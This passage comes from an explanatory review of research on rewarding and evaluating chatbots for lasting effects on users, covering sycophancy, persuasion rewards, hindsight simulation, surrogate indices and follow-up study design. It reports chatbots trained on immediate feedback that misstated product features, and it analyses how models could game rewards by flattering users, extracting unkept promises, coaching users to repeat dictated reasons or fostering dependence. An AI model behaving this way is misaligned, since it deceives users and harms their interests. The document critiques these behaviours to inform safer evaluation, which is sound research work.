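At the end of the month, emotional health was the same in both groups, and the confidence interval excludes a difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. The trial also found no clear difference in loneliness or social connection. It compared warmer with colder chatbots, so it can't show whether either was better than no chatbot.

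Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers typically use in training, overestimate how much people will like this behaviour in the long run. In their data, the warmer versions' advantage was almost three times as large in the first rating as it was later. But the warmer versions still rated higher after a month, so a developer who waited for later ratings would have made the same choice.

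Measuring whether people want to come back would not have changed the choice. People who used the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended and reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship. Across the whole trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person would develop this pattern.

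Sycophancy kept its appeal better than warmth did. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, the longest of which followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most participants had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group had none.

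People who talked to the sycophantic version found it more helpful, felt better afterward, and were more inclined to act on its advice than people who talked to the neutral version. They also felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

They did not become more open to being wrong or feel better understood by other people. Their satisfaction with their real social interactions averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. That difference is small and comes from a measure the researchers had planned as exploratory. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with others. The researchers also chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so affirmation may do less harm in ordinary conversations.

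Offering people a choice of chatbot doesn't solve the problem. In another of the studies, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with about a third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

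Immediate feelings can also make a conversation look worse than it is. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to discuss either a personal problem or their hobbies with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Right afterwards, those who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later, and by then the difference had disappeared. Rewarding good mood at the end of the chat would have taught the model to steer people away from their problems, even though discussing them did no measurable lasting harm.

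The advice seemed to influence what people did. At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had chatted about their hobbies. Participants who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were also more likely to report following it. Yet the problem group was no better off on average than the hobby group.

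Luettgau and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of what they had done, and some participants may have wanted to appear consistent. People who reported following advice also reported greater improvements in well-being, but this was just as true in the hobby group, so people who follow advice may differ from those who don't. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them. If flattery was the cause, rewarding a chatbot when people act on its advice could also encourage sycophancy.

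Giving the model personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Well-being at the follow-up was also slightly higher than with the impersonal version, though no higher than in the hobby group. A change that makes advice more persuasive can therefore also leave people slightly better off.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked to a model about relationships every day for five days. Some used a version with access to earlier conversations, others a version with details from a survey, and the rest a version with no personal information. Changes in how close people felt to the model and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. A developer who added a memory feature would therefore need a control group to tell whether it had changed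 the ratings.

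## Rewards that include later outcomes

Developers can make the reward reflect what happens after a conversation by penalising changes of mind, simulating the consequences before anyone gives a rating, predicting the later outcome from early measurements, or waiting to measure the outcome itself. These methods become slower and more expensive in roughly that order, and a chatbot can learn to exploit weaknesses in any of them.

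### Penalising changes of mind

The fundraising chatbot in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* loses points when people go back on what they said. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, of the Japanese company KDDI Research, built it from the *Persuasion for Good* chats. At each turn the system picks one of 27 strategies, such as praising the user or appealing to logic, and usually answers with a sentence from the original chats. Three small models estimate the person's agreement, donation and change of mind, and the reward combines the estimates:

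reward = 0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind

The paper's printed formula uses the subscript for change of mind in the first term as well. Taken literally, the formula would give a net bonus of 0.2 for changing one's mind, but the text makes clear that the first term stands for agreement.

The weights, which the researchers set from experience, leave a loophole. The table assumes that each part of the reward ranges from 0 to 1.

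| What the person does | Agreement | Donation | Change of mind | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees and gives the full $2 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Agrees and gives nothing | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Declines and gives nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Declines, then gives the full $2 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

A broken promise scores 0.2 more than an honest refusal, so a chatbot can still gain by collecting promises that people won't keep. The penalty would have to be at least 0.4 to remove that advantage. The last row follows from the researchers' description of their data, which also counts people who declined and then donated as having changed their minds. The chatbot would therefore lose points when someone declined, thought it over and decided to give.

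Including the penalty reduced predicted changes of mind and slightly increased predicted donations. But a language model played the donors, and the researchers also used predicted rewards to judge the results. In tests, the three predictors explained about 1% of the variation (R²) in agreement, 16% in donations and 6% in changes of mind. The figure for agreement was not significantly above zero, although agreement has as much weight in the reward as the donation. A chatbot can score well on predictions this poor without changing what real people would do.

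The penalty also covers only a short period, because no one contacted the original participants weeks later. If a developer penalised only retractions during the conversation, a chatbot could avoid them by ending the conversation as soon as someone agreed. The developer could fix this by replacing the last term with a record of who had cancelled a month later, but would have to wait for that record.

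### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

Someone who rates advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which evaluators see a simulated outcome before they give their rating.

The method starts from the user's utility, which is the total benefit she gets from what happens after the conversation, with later benefits counting for less. Feedback can reflect either of two estimates of it:

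Foresight value = expected utility, given what the user believes after the conversation

Hindsight value = expected utility, given what a world model predicts

The world model is a language model that predicts the consequences of the user's decision. If developers leave the conversation out of its prompt, the chatbot can't raise the hindsight value by creating false hopes, as it can with the foresight value.

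In the main experiment, a simulated customer was shopping for a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which of three products had it. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying a product without the feature had a utility of −1. For a suitable product, utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scored 1. A large Llama model served as both the customer and the world model. The table shows the results for a smaller Llama model that the researchers trained on the customer's preferences.

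| When the customer gave feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Utility (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The version trained with hindsight correctly said that none had it. Its customers were less satisfied on average but better off. The researchers found similar results for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses.

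They then recruited 200 people to shop in the same kind of scenario, using prewritten answers from two versions of another Llama model. Participants rated the service, and those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
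| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People at first rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one left people much worse off. This is good evidence that asking for ratings later can matter more than collecting more of them. However, the task had a clear right answer that the researchers could reveal within minutes.

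Persuasion is harder to simulate than shopping. The shopping outcome depended on a table of product features, but in the donation chat the world model would have to predict whether one woman will still hold her opinion of a charity a month later. The results of the follow-up studies vary too much to give a reliable rule for predicting this. The outcome also depends on what the chatbot said to her, so the model that simulates her later self needs the conversation as input. This removes some of the separation that protects the hindsight value. For example, if the simulated donor never forgets a promise, training will reward the chatbot for extracting promises.

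The simulation also has to run far enough into the future. Liang and colleagues prove that the maximum it can miss shrinks with each additional step it simulates. If each day's benefits count for 1% less than the previous day's, a 30-day simulation could still miss up to 73% of the largest possible difference between two conversations. Reducing that to 5% takes about 300 days. These are worst cases, but a belief that causes harm slowly could come close to them.

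### Predicting the later outcome

A developer can estimate later outcomes from what happened to earlier users instead of simulating them. A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that stands in for a later one, such as tumour size for survival in a cancer trial. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) describe how to combine several surrogates.

The method uses two sets of data. One comes from past users and contains their early measurements, their background and the later outcome. The other comes from a new experiment and has everything except the later outcome. The calculation has two steps:

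Index = average later outcome among past users with the same early measurements and background

Estimated lasting effect = average index in the treated group − average index in the control group

The second formula applies when researchers randomly assign people to the groups. To use the index as a reward, a developer would compute it for each user when the conversation ends.

The estimate is right only under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness requires that, among people with the same background, chance alone determines who gets which version of the chatbot, and a randomised experiment guarantees this. Surrogacy requires that, once the early measurements and background are known, the version of the chatbot doesn't help predict the later outcome. Comparability requires that the same early measurements predict the same later outcome in both sets of data. Researchers can't test surrogacy or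 comparability until they collect later outcomes in the new experiment.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, which had raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They built the index from records in three other places. Using only the first 18 months of data, their estimate was close to that figure, with a standard error 35% smaller. The nine-year average includes those 18 months, which made the test easier.

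The invented charity test of pressing and explaining shows how the method can fail. Suppose a developer builds the index from people who heard an explanation, and 60% of those who agreed still agreed later. The index is then 60% for a "yes" and zero for a "no".

| Tactic | Agree at the end | Prediction built on explaining | Prediction built on both tactics | True lasting agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
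| Pressing | 60% | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| Explaining | 40% | 24% | 14% | 24% |

The index predicts three times the true value for pressing and ranks the worse tactic first. The surrogacy and comparability assumptions both fail, because a "yes" under pressure predicts a different later outcome from a "yes" after an explanation. Including equal numbers of people from both tactics makes the prediction for pressing less extreme, but the order stays wrong because the index still treats every "yes" alike and can only rank the tactics by immediate agreement.

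Also measuring whether people can give a reason of their own could fix this. Suppose that agreement lasts 70% of the time when they can and 10% of the time when they can't, whichever tactic they heard. If five-sixths of those who agree after an explanation can give a reason, but only one-sixth of those who agree under pressure can, the index gives the correct values of 24% for explanation and 12% for pressure.

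Once the developer rewards the index, however, a chatbot can learn to dictate a reason and have the user repeat it. If everyone who agreed under pressure repeated a dictated reason, the index would predict lasting agreement of 42% while the true figure stayed at 12%. Athey and colleagues describe a similar problem with advertising. Clicks may predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but clickbait attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Measuring time spent on the website as well as clicks should reduce the error, just as using several tests reduces the problem of teachers preparing pupils for one exam.

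Hidden differences between people cause another error. Someone who already likes the charity is more likely both to say yes and to keep giving, so a "yes" would predict later gifts even if getting it had no effect on them. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), such confounding leads surrogates to overestimate long-term effects. In extreme cases, a change can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adapts the method to data with unobserved confounding.

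Online companies have the most experience with surrogates, and their results are fairly encouraging. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that predictions from 14 days of Netflix data led to the same statistical conclusion as the 63-day results about 95% of the time, but missed between a fifth and a third of the changes that were clearly beneficial at 63 days. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index closely matched the effect on 18-month revenue, while targeting people by short-term revenue alone did not detectably improve on existing practice.

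*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that a change with a good short-term effect rarely has a bad long-term one, but they knew of exceptions. In one, Facebook switched off some quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

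That experience mostly concerns engagement and revenue, which are easier to record than beliefs. Even plausible signs of a change in belief can fail, as when the amount of change talk in counselling had almost no relationship to later behaviour. Companies also usually apply surrogates to product changes that people designed for other reasons, whereas reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the score. One workshop participant gave the example of a team that uses activity on day seven to predict activity on day 60. The team can raise day-seven activity by sending a notification every seven days, but the earlier relationship between the two then no longer holds. A developer who trains on an index therefore has to keep following up some users of each new version and rebuild the index from their answers.

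### Waiting for the real outcome

Measuring the real outcome avoids these prediction errors but takes time. If a charity's chatbot has 1,000 conversations a day and the charity follows up after 60 days, the chatbot will have had about 60,000 conversations before the first result arrives.

Spotify had the same problem with new podcasts. The company wanted to recommend shows that people would keep playing for two months, but a new show has no two-month record. The method in Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues' *Impatient Bandits* (2025) starts with estimates based on complete records for older shows. It updates the estimate for each new show as listening data comes in, and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. To choose a recommendation, it draws one plausible value for each show from its range of uncertainty and picks the show with the highest draw. A show with a slow first week can therefore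 still be recommended over one with a good first week.

In a live test, the method worked significantly better than a system that ignored the partial results. How much it helps depends on how well early listening predicts later listening. If early data contain no information about the final outcome, the method's theoretical guarantee is the same as for waiting for that outcome.

A charity could treat its tactics as Spotify treats podcasts, updating its estimates as people pay, cancel or renew. Attitudes are harder to measure, because Spotify records listening automatically but a charity has to ask people what they think. Each survey also reminds them of the conversation, which could make any change in attitude last longer. The method also needs options that the system can try many times. A dozen tactics would work, but individual replies may not, because a chatbot may never write exactly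 the same one twice.

Companies often use return visits as the later outcome because they are easy to record. An early example, *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019), treats a short gap between visits as a sign of satisfaction. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta trained a classifier to predict whether a chatbot user would start a new session within six hours. They use it to decide which versions to test, not as a training reward. In 113 comparisons, the uncalibrated classifier score got the direction of a significant seven-day effect wrong 31 times, while a combination of signals calibrated against online results never did. But a user may come back within six hours because the first answer was useless, and a return visit doesn't show what she will believe in a month.

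Developers can ask people directly about later outcomes, but some may not reply. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, argue that developers should collect ratings again after people have acted on a chatbot's advice. They built a browser extension that asks for a rating after a conversation and checks for a later email on the same topic, such as a hotel booking. When it finds one, it shows the user the original conversation and asks whether she would now rate it differently.

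Eight people used the extension for two weeks. Only 71 of their 182 recorded conversations received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed 40 times, 32 of them downward. One participant had relied on ChatGPT's answer to confidently tell colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy was no longer in force. The overall fall in trust was only just significant (p = 0.045), and the researchers tested five kinds of rating, so this is weak evidence of a general decline. Asking people whether they would change a rating may also encourage them to change it. The extension misses any outcome that produces no email, and the researchers did not train a model on the ratings.

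Missing replies can also skew the training of a chatbot that does learn from follow-up replies. In the charity example, suppose each tactic is used on 1,000 people, and 60% of those who still agree answer the follow-up. Among those who no longer agree or never did, 40% answer if they heard an explanation, but only 10% answer if the chatbot pressed them.

| Tactic | True lasting agreement | Replies | Agreement among replies | Agreement if silence counts as "no" |
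|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing | 12% | 160 | 45% | 7% |
| Explaining | 24% | 448 | 32% | 14% |

If the reward is averaged only over people who reply, pressing people to agree scores higher because it drives away those it fails to persuade, and they aren't counted. Counting silence as a "no" corrects the ranking in this case, but a chatbot could then raise its score by making people feel they owe it an answer.

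If a chatbot wrote ten replies and the user still agrees two months later, the outcome alone doesn't show which reply the developer should reinforce. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem. Randomly varying the wording of one reply would help, but detecting an increase in lasting agreement from 20% to 21% would take about 25,500 people for each wording.

In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) describe a reward for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They trained a model to predict 39 things a user might do after each reply, such as express an insight, complain, or return within a certain number of days. The reward is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities, with negative weights for unwanted behaviour.

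Predicted return barely differed from one possible reply to another. In simulations, choosing replies by predicted return alone raised predicted retention less than half as much as choosing them by a sum of 26 signals. The researchers report that a version trained on the combined signals also improved long-term retention among real users.

The simulations also show how a chatbot could increase return visits through sycophancy, which a developer who looked only at those visits could mistake for help. Rewarding user agreement alone achieved 95% of the combined reward's gain in predicted retention. Simulated users who talked to chatbots optimised for agreement and similar signals wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as people disclosing less, not feeling better.

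How a developer trains on the reward also matters. When the researchers optimised the combined reward directly with reinforcement learning, instead of teaching the model to prefer the best of its own replies, the average reply grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content.

The company chose return visits over a standard depression questionnaire because surveys burden users and many don't complete them. It points out that people who use Ash more tend to improve more. But people who are improving may be more willing to keep using it, so the correlation doesn't show that raising retention would improve users' health.

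*MICA* (2026) takes another approach to credit assignment in emotional support, separating a reply's immediate effect on the user's state from its delayed effect on the rest of the conversation. The users are simulated, and the method measures effects only until the conversation ends, so it doesn't yet address what people think weeks later.

### What should be rewarded

Even if a developer could cheaply learn what every user believed a year later, that alone would not justify rewarding a chatbot for lasting changes in belief. If a chatbot convinced a man that his relatives were spying on him, its score would increase at every follow-up where he still believed it.

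Rewarding persistence also gives a chatbot an incentive to keep people from reconsidering the opinions it persuaded them to adopt. Good arguments can make an opinion last, but so can persuading someone that every critic is dishonest. A woman who read more about the charity and sensibly changed her mind would count as a failure. If the outcome includes returning to the chatbot, it would also count as a success when someone can no longer make a decision without it.

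*Position* (2026) calls for language models optimised for people's well-being. It objects to single-session rewards because well-being can require discomfort, uncertainty or disagreement. It cites a widely reported case in which a late-night chat grew into an all-consuming story. For days, the assistant reinforced the user's sense of progress and urgency while the user's sleep and eating deteriorated. A reward for lasting belief or continued use could have scored those conversations highly, so measuring outcomes later does not protect users if the developer measures the wrong ones.

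Developers could reward a chatbot for lasting beliefs only when those beliefs are accurate. At the follow-up, a charity might ask people how much of its income goes to children and score their answers. This would penalise false claims like those that accompanied some of the gains in political persuasion. But a chatbot can also mislead people with true statements. It could describe the charity's successes and never mention another charity that does the same work for half the cost. A donor could then answer every question correctly and still make a choice she would have rejected had she known about the other charity. Extra questions help only with omissions the developer thinks of. And no factual test can settle how much a donor should care about child poverty compared with her own savings.

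A reward can instead measure progress on the user's own goals, which lets her decide what counts as a good outcome. The developer of a chatbot for smokers, for example, would check whether people who wanted to quit were still not smoking six months later. But conversations can change those goals. If the developer scores the chatbot against the goal recorded at the start, it loses points for talking someone out of a dangerous diet. If users can revise their goals, it can gain points by persuading a smoker that cutting down is enough. Users' goals can also harm other people, and the score doesn't count that harm.

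Endorsement on reflection allows for a change in the user's goal. The developer would tell the user how the chatbot had tried to influence her, show her the best case on the other side, and ask whether she was glad of the change. This information is essential, since people in the shopping study who had used the misleading chatbot were content until they found out what they had bought. But a chatbot can also change how someone judges new information. A person who has come to believe in a conspiracy may read the evidence against it, conclude that the conspirators planted it, and sincerely endorse her new belief.

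These criteria fail in different cases, which is a reason to require all of them instead of adding their scores. A factual test could catch the conspiracy believer's false belief, and a donor who learns about the cheaper charity can withdraw her endorsement. In a weighted sum, a high score on one criterion can make up for failure on another, just as agreement outweighed the penalty for a broken promise in the fundraising reward.

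In the donation chat, the charity would give the chatbot no credit when the woman said yes. It would give credit later, and only if she was still donating, could describe the charity's work accurately, and was glad of her decision after learning how the chatbot had tried to persuade her and what it had left out. Few conversations would earn this reward, so the chatbot would learn from it slowly. A general assistant needs such a reward less, because most of its users never asked it to change their minds. Its developer could give no points for persuasion and use follow-ups only to reject versions that leave people misinformed, dependent or regretful.

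## How to measure lasting change in an evaluation

The charity has to contact people again long after the chat to find out whether a chatbot that presses them or one that explains the charity's work leaves more lasting support. A suitable experiment takes about six months, and the hardest parts are recruiting enough people and getting them to answer a second time.

### Setting up the comparison

The charity first asks each participant to rate several charities, including itself, from 0 to 100. It then randomly assigns the participant to the pressing version, the explaining version or a neutral conversation about recycling. Random assignment makes the three groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If the groups' ratings differ later, the cause must be the conversations, chance or differences in who came back to answer.

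Each version's effect is its difference from the neutral group, so the control conversation must not argue for anything. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, but their control group read cards that also argued for one side. In the health experiments, where people chose between two food supplements, one version of the chatbot was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had. That version may still have had an effect, because the cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were persuasive too.

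A rating taken before the chat makes the later comparison more precise, since much of the variation in final ratings comes from opinions people already held. But someone who has given a rating may repeat it later to seem consistent. Asking about several charities makes each rating harder to remember.

The analysis should include everyone the charity assigned to a group, even those who left the chat after a minute, because the pressing version may drive sceptics away. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with expert persuaders, between 3.5% and 5% of participants left after being matched with a partner but before giving a final answer. That share differed between conditions in two of the four experiments.

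Participants rate the charities again right after the chat, then a week, a month and six months later. Earlier studies suggest that most of the change in ratings fades in the first month or two. The one-week survey can distinguish a change that vanished overnight from one that faded slowly, which a single late survey couldn't do. The one-month survey allows comparison with published results, and the six-month survey shows whether any change remains after the rapid fading.

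The charity could test whether the surveys themselves help the change last by randomly choosing a third of each group to skip the surveys at one week and one month. If their answers at six months match everyone else's, the earlier surveys probably made little difference. The charity should also publish its follow-up dates and the outcomes it will measure in advance, so that it can't choose whichever follow-up looks best.

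### Consent and debriefing

Before agreeing to take part, people should know that they may talk to an AI, that it may try to persuade them and that the researchers will contact them again. The charity can withhold the exact tactics, because knowing them may change how people react.

Telling participants about the tactics afterwards can undo the change that a follow-up is supposed to measure, but participants may need to be told. The non-profits, investment funds and supplements in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments were all invented, so participants needed to know that their choices had not been real. The researchers debriefed them at the end of the session with a video, written instructions and a compulsory quiz. Using invented non-profits also makes it impossible to check whether donors give to the same organisation again.

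When the chatbot's claims are accurate and the stakes are low, an ethics committee might allow the charity to postpone the full debriefing until the last survey, as long as the consent form says some information will come later. When the chatbot may mislead people, waiting is much harder to defend, because someone who believes a false claim about a medicine could act on it the same evening. In that case, the researchers should correct every false claim before the first session ends.

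The follow-ups would then measure how much of a false belief remains after a correction. This matters because a sleeper effect could bring some of the belief back. If a participant's false belief has returned a month later, the researchers can correct it again. These corrections protect participants, but they also prevent the experiment from showing how long a harmful false belief would last without one.

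### Choosing what to measure

No single outcome captures lasting change, and each can mislead in its own way.

| Outcome | How the charity could measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | The average of three ratings from 0 to 100 | People may give the answer they think the researchers want |
| Resistance to a counter-argument | Another rating after people read the best case against the charity | Someone who ignores all criticism scores as well as someone with good reasons |
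| Verified behaviour | Payment records | A monthly payment can continue because the donor forgot about it |
| Cancellation or reversal | Cancelled payments and requests for refunds | People may cancel because they lost a job, or keep paying because cancelling is difficult |
| Regret | Asking whether they would make the same decision again | People defend past choices, and the question itself can suggest that something went wrong |
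| Endorsement after disclosure | Explaining the tactic, then asking whether they are glad of the result | Anger about the tactic can turn people against a decision that was sound |

Random assignment doesn't stop people from answering to please the researcher. Participants who heard the charity's case can guess which answer would please, while those who discussed recycling can't, so a difference between the groups may reflect politeness rather than persuasion. The charity can reduce this bias by sending the follow-up under another name and placing its questions among unrelated ones, as the deep canvassing researchers did. It should also check answers against records wherever it can.

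In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show why evaluations need usage records. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The control group gave them up for a day rather than not at all, partly to reduce the effect of participants' expectations on their answers. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time with AI than the control group. But usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. Some people may have overstated how much they had cut back, or the records may have been too few and too variable to detect a real reduction.

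The order of the questions also matters, because each question can affect later answers. At six months, the charity should ask about the attitude, present the counter-argument, ask about the attitude again, and then ask about regret. The disclosure has to come last, because participants can't forget it when they answer later questions. If the charity presented the counter-argument at one month instead, the six-month results would include its effect.

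Counting manipulative tactics in the transcripts can't replace these measurements. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to use such tactics, 30.3% of its replies in the public policy experiments contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a goal. Yet people's beliefs and actions often didn't differ significantly between the two versions. A low count doesn't show that a chatbot has little influence, though a developer may still want to forbid manipulation because it is wrong.

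### How many people the charity needs

The number of people depends on the size of the effect the charity wants to detect. For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual formula is:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (effect)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size. The table assumes that ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the table's first two effects, the first right after conversations with an AI and the second five to ten months later.

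| Effect to detect | Answers needed per group | People to recruit per group if 40% return |
|---|---|---|
| 12.9 points, right after | 38 | No return needed |
| 1.9 points, months later | About 1,740 | About 4,350 |
| 1 point, months later | About 6,280 | About 15,700 |

The later effect is about a seventh of the immediate one, but detecting it takes 46 times as many answers because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. With three groups, the charity would have to recruit about 13,050 people. An evaluation with 38 people per group could easily detect the immediate effect but would almost certainly miss the lasting one, so a developer might report "no lasting effect" only because the study was too small.

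The last row shows why comparing two versions is harder than showing that either one works. If pressing has a lasting effect of 1 point and explaining has a lasting effect of 2 points, the charity needs the larger sample to tell them apart.

Adjusting for people's first ratings can reduce the number of answers needed. If first and last ratings have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment removes about half of the variation in the last ratings, because 1 − 0.7² is 0.51. The charity would then need about 890 answers per group to detect an effect of 1.9 points. Without the adjustment, it could still recruit fewer people if more of them returned. At the 69% return rate that Hackenburg and colleagues achieved in their opinion experiments, getting 1,740 answers would require about 2,520 recruits per group instead of 4,350.

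### Why the retention ratio needs an interval

The interval for the AI's later effect is 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the AI's retention ratio could be anywhere from about 3% to 25%. With that much uncertainty, two chatbots with measured ratios of 10% and 20% might not differ at all.

Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the immediate effect of 12.9 points as exact. An evaluator can include the uncertainty in both effects by drawing a new random sample from the participants, allowing repeats, and recalculating the ratio. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the ratios gives the interval. Each draw should keep a person's two answers together, since people who were unusually receptive on the first day may also give unusually high ratings later.

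The ratio of the later effect to the immediate effect is much less certain when the immediate effect is small. If a chatbot moved people by 3 points and 14% of that lasted, the later effect would be 0.42 points. With the same margin of error of about 1.45 points, the ratio could be anywhere from −34% to 62%. The charity should therefore report the later effect in points first and the ratio as a supplement.

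The immediate and later effects should also come from the same people. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the immediate effect using only the conversations that people rated again. If the charity divided the later effect among people who returned by the immediate effect among everyone, the ratio would partly reflect who returned.

### When people don't come back

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and invited them to a second survey about a year later. Only 439 (37%) returned. Among them, people who kept up heavier use tended to report lower well-being. The study was observational, so it can't show that the app caused this, but it provides unusually detailed information about attrition.

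Most participants who missed the second survey had already left Prolific, the recruitment site. About 60% of the original participants were no longer active there, but more than 90% of the roughly 480 the researchers could still contact took part. A developer that follows up with its own users could avoid this loss, although it may most need to hear from people who have deleted the app.

Of the 1,182 people at the start, 439 returned later. Someone whose use of the app was one standard deviation above average had 37% lower odds of returning, and people with higher well-being were also less likely to return. Comparing the average well-being of all 1,182 at the start with that of the 439 later would therefore probably show a fall even if nobody had changed.

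Reweighting can correct for differences like these if researchers recorded them at the start. Suppose the charity's chatbot has a lasting effect of 1 point on sceptics and 3 points on people who already liked the charity. Each group makes up half of the sample, so the true average is 2. If 20% of the sceptics and 60% of the others return, the average among returners is 2.5. The charity can bring the average back to 2 by counting each returning sceptic five times (1 divided by 0.2) and each of the other returners 1.67 times (1 divided by 0.6). The method fails if the sceptics who return differ from other sceptics in a way the charity didn't record, such as being less annoyed by the chat.

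Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which is meant to account for unrecorded differences as well. It estimates each person's chance of returning, then adjusts the main analysis for any correlation between the unexplained parts of returning and of the outcome. It works best with a variable that affects whether people return but not how they answer. The number of tasks people had completed on Prolific is a plausible candidate, since an increase of one standard deviation roughly doubled the odds of returning. But the method depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, and the researchers accept that it can't remove every bias.

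Bounds show how much the result could change, and they don't assume that researchers have recorded everything relevant. Lee bounds, which Hackenburg and colleagues used for people who dropped out during the session, apply when one group returns more often than another. Suppose 40% of the charity's neutral group return but only 39% of the group that heard the pressing version. The charity recalculates the effect twice, once without the highest 2.5% of the neutral group's ratings and once without the lowest 2.5%. If the ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, each removal shifts the neutral average by about 1.2 points. An estimate of 1.9 points then becomes a range from 0.7 to 3.1, not including sampling error.

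A one-percentage-point difference in return rates can therefore matter a great deal when the lasting effect is small. The calculation also assumes that pressing people never makes anyone more likely to return, and its result applies only to people who would have returned after either conversation.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 85.9% of the two-week group and 74.3% of the one-day group completed the final survey, possibly because the first group could earn a bonus of $80 and the second only $5.71. The same calculation would widen the estimate by about a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction, before adjusting for people's first answers. The reported reduction in loneliness was only a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers found similar effects after reweighting, so the result could well be right, but that depends on whether they recorded what made people drop out.

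### Following people through repeated conversations

For *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) collected 3,080 conversations from 770 Italian adults, who each talked to a language model four times, a week apart. Each person kept the same topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation) and the same model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-chat V3 or Mistral Large).

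Each conversation lasted ten turns. The model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the participant's first message and later not to let them change the subject. Cards on the screen encouraged participants to challenge the model in return. After each session, participants rated how strongly they still held their original view and how much the conversation had changed it. They also said how they would split an imaginary €100 between themselves and a relevant charity.

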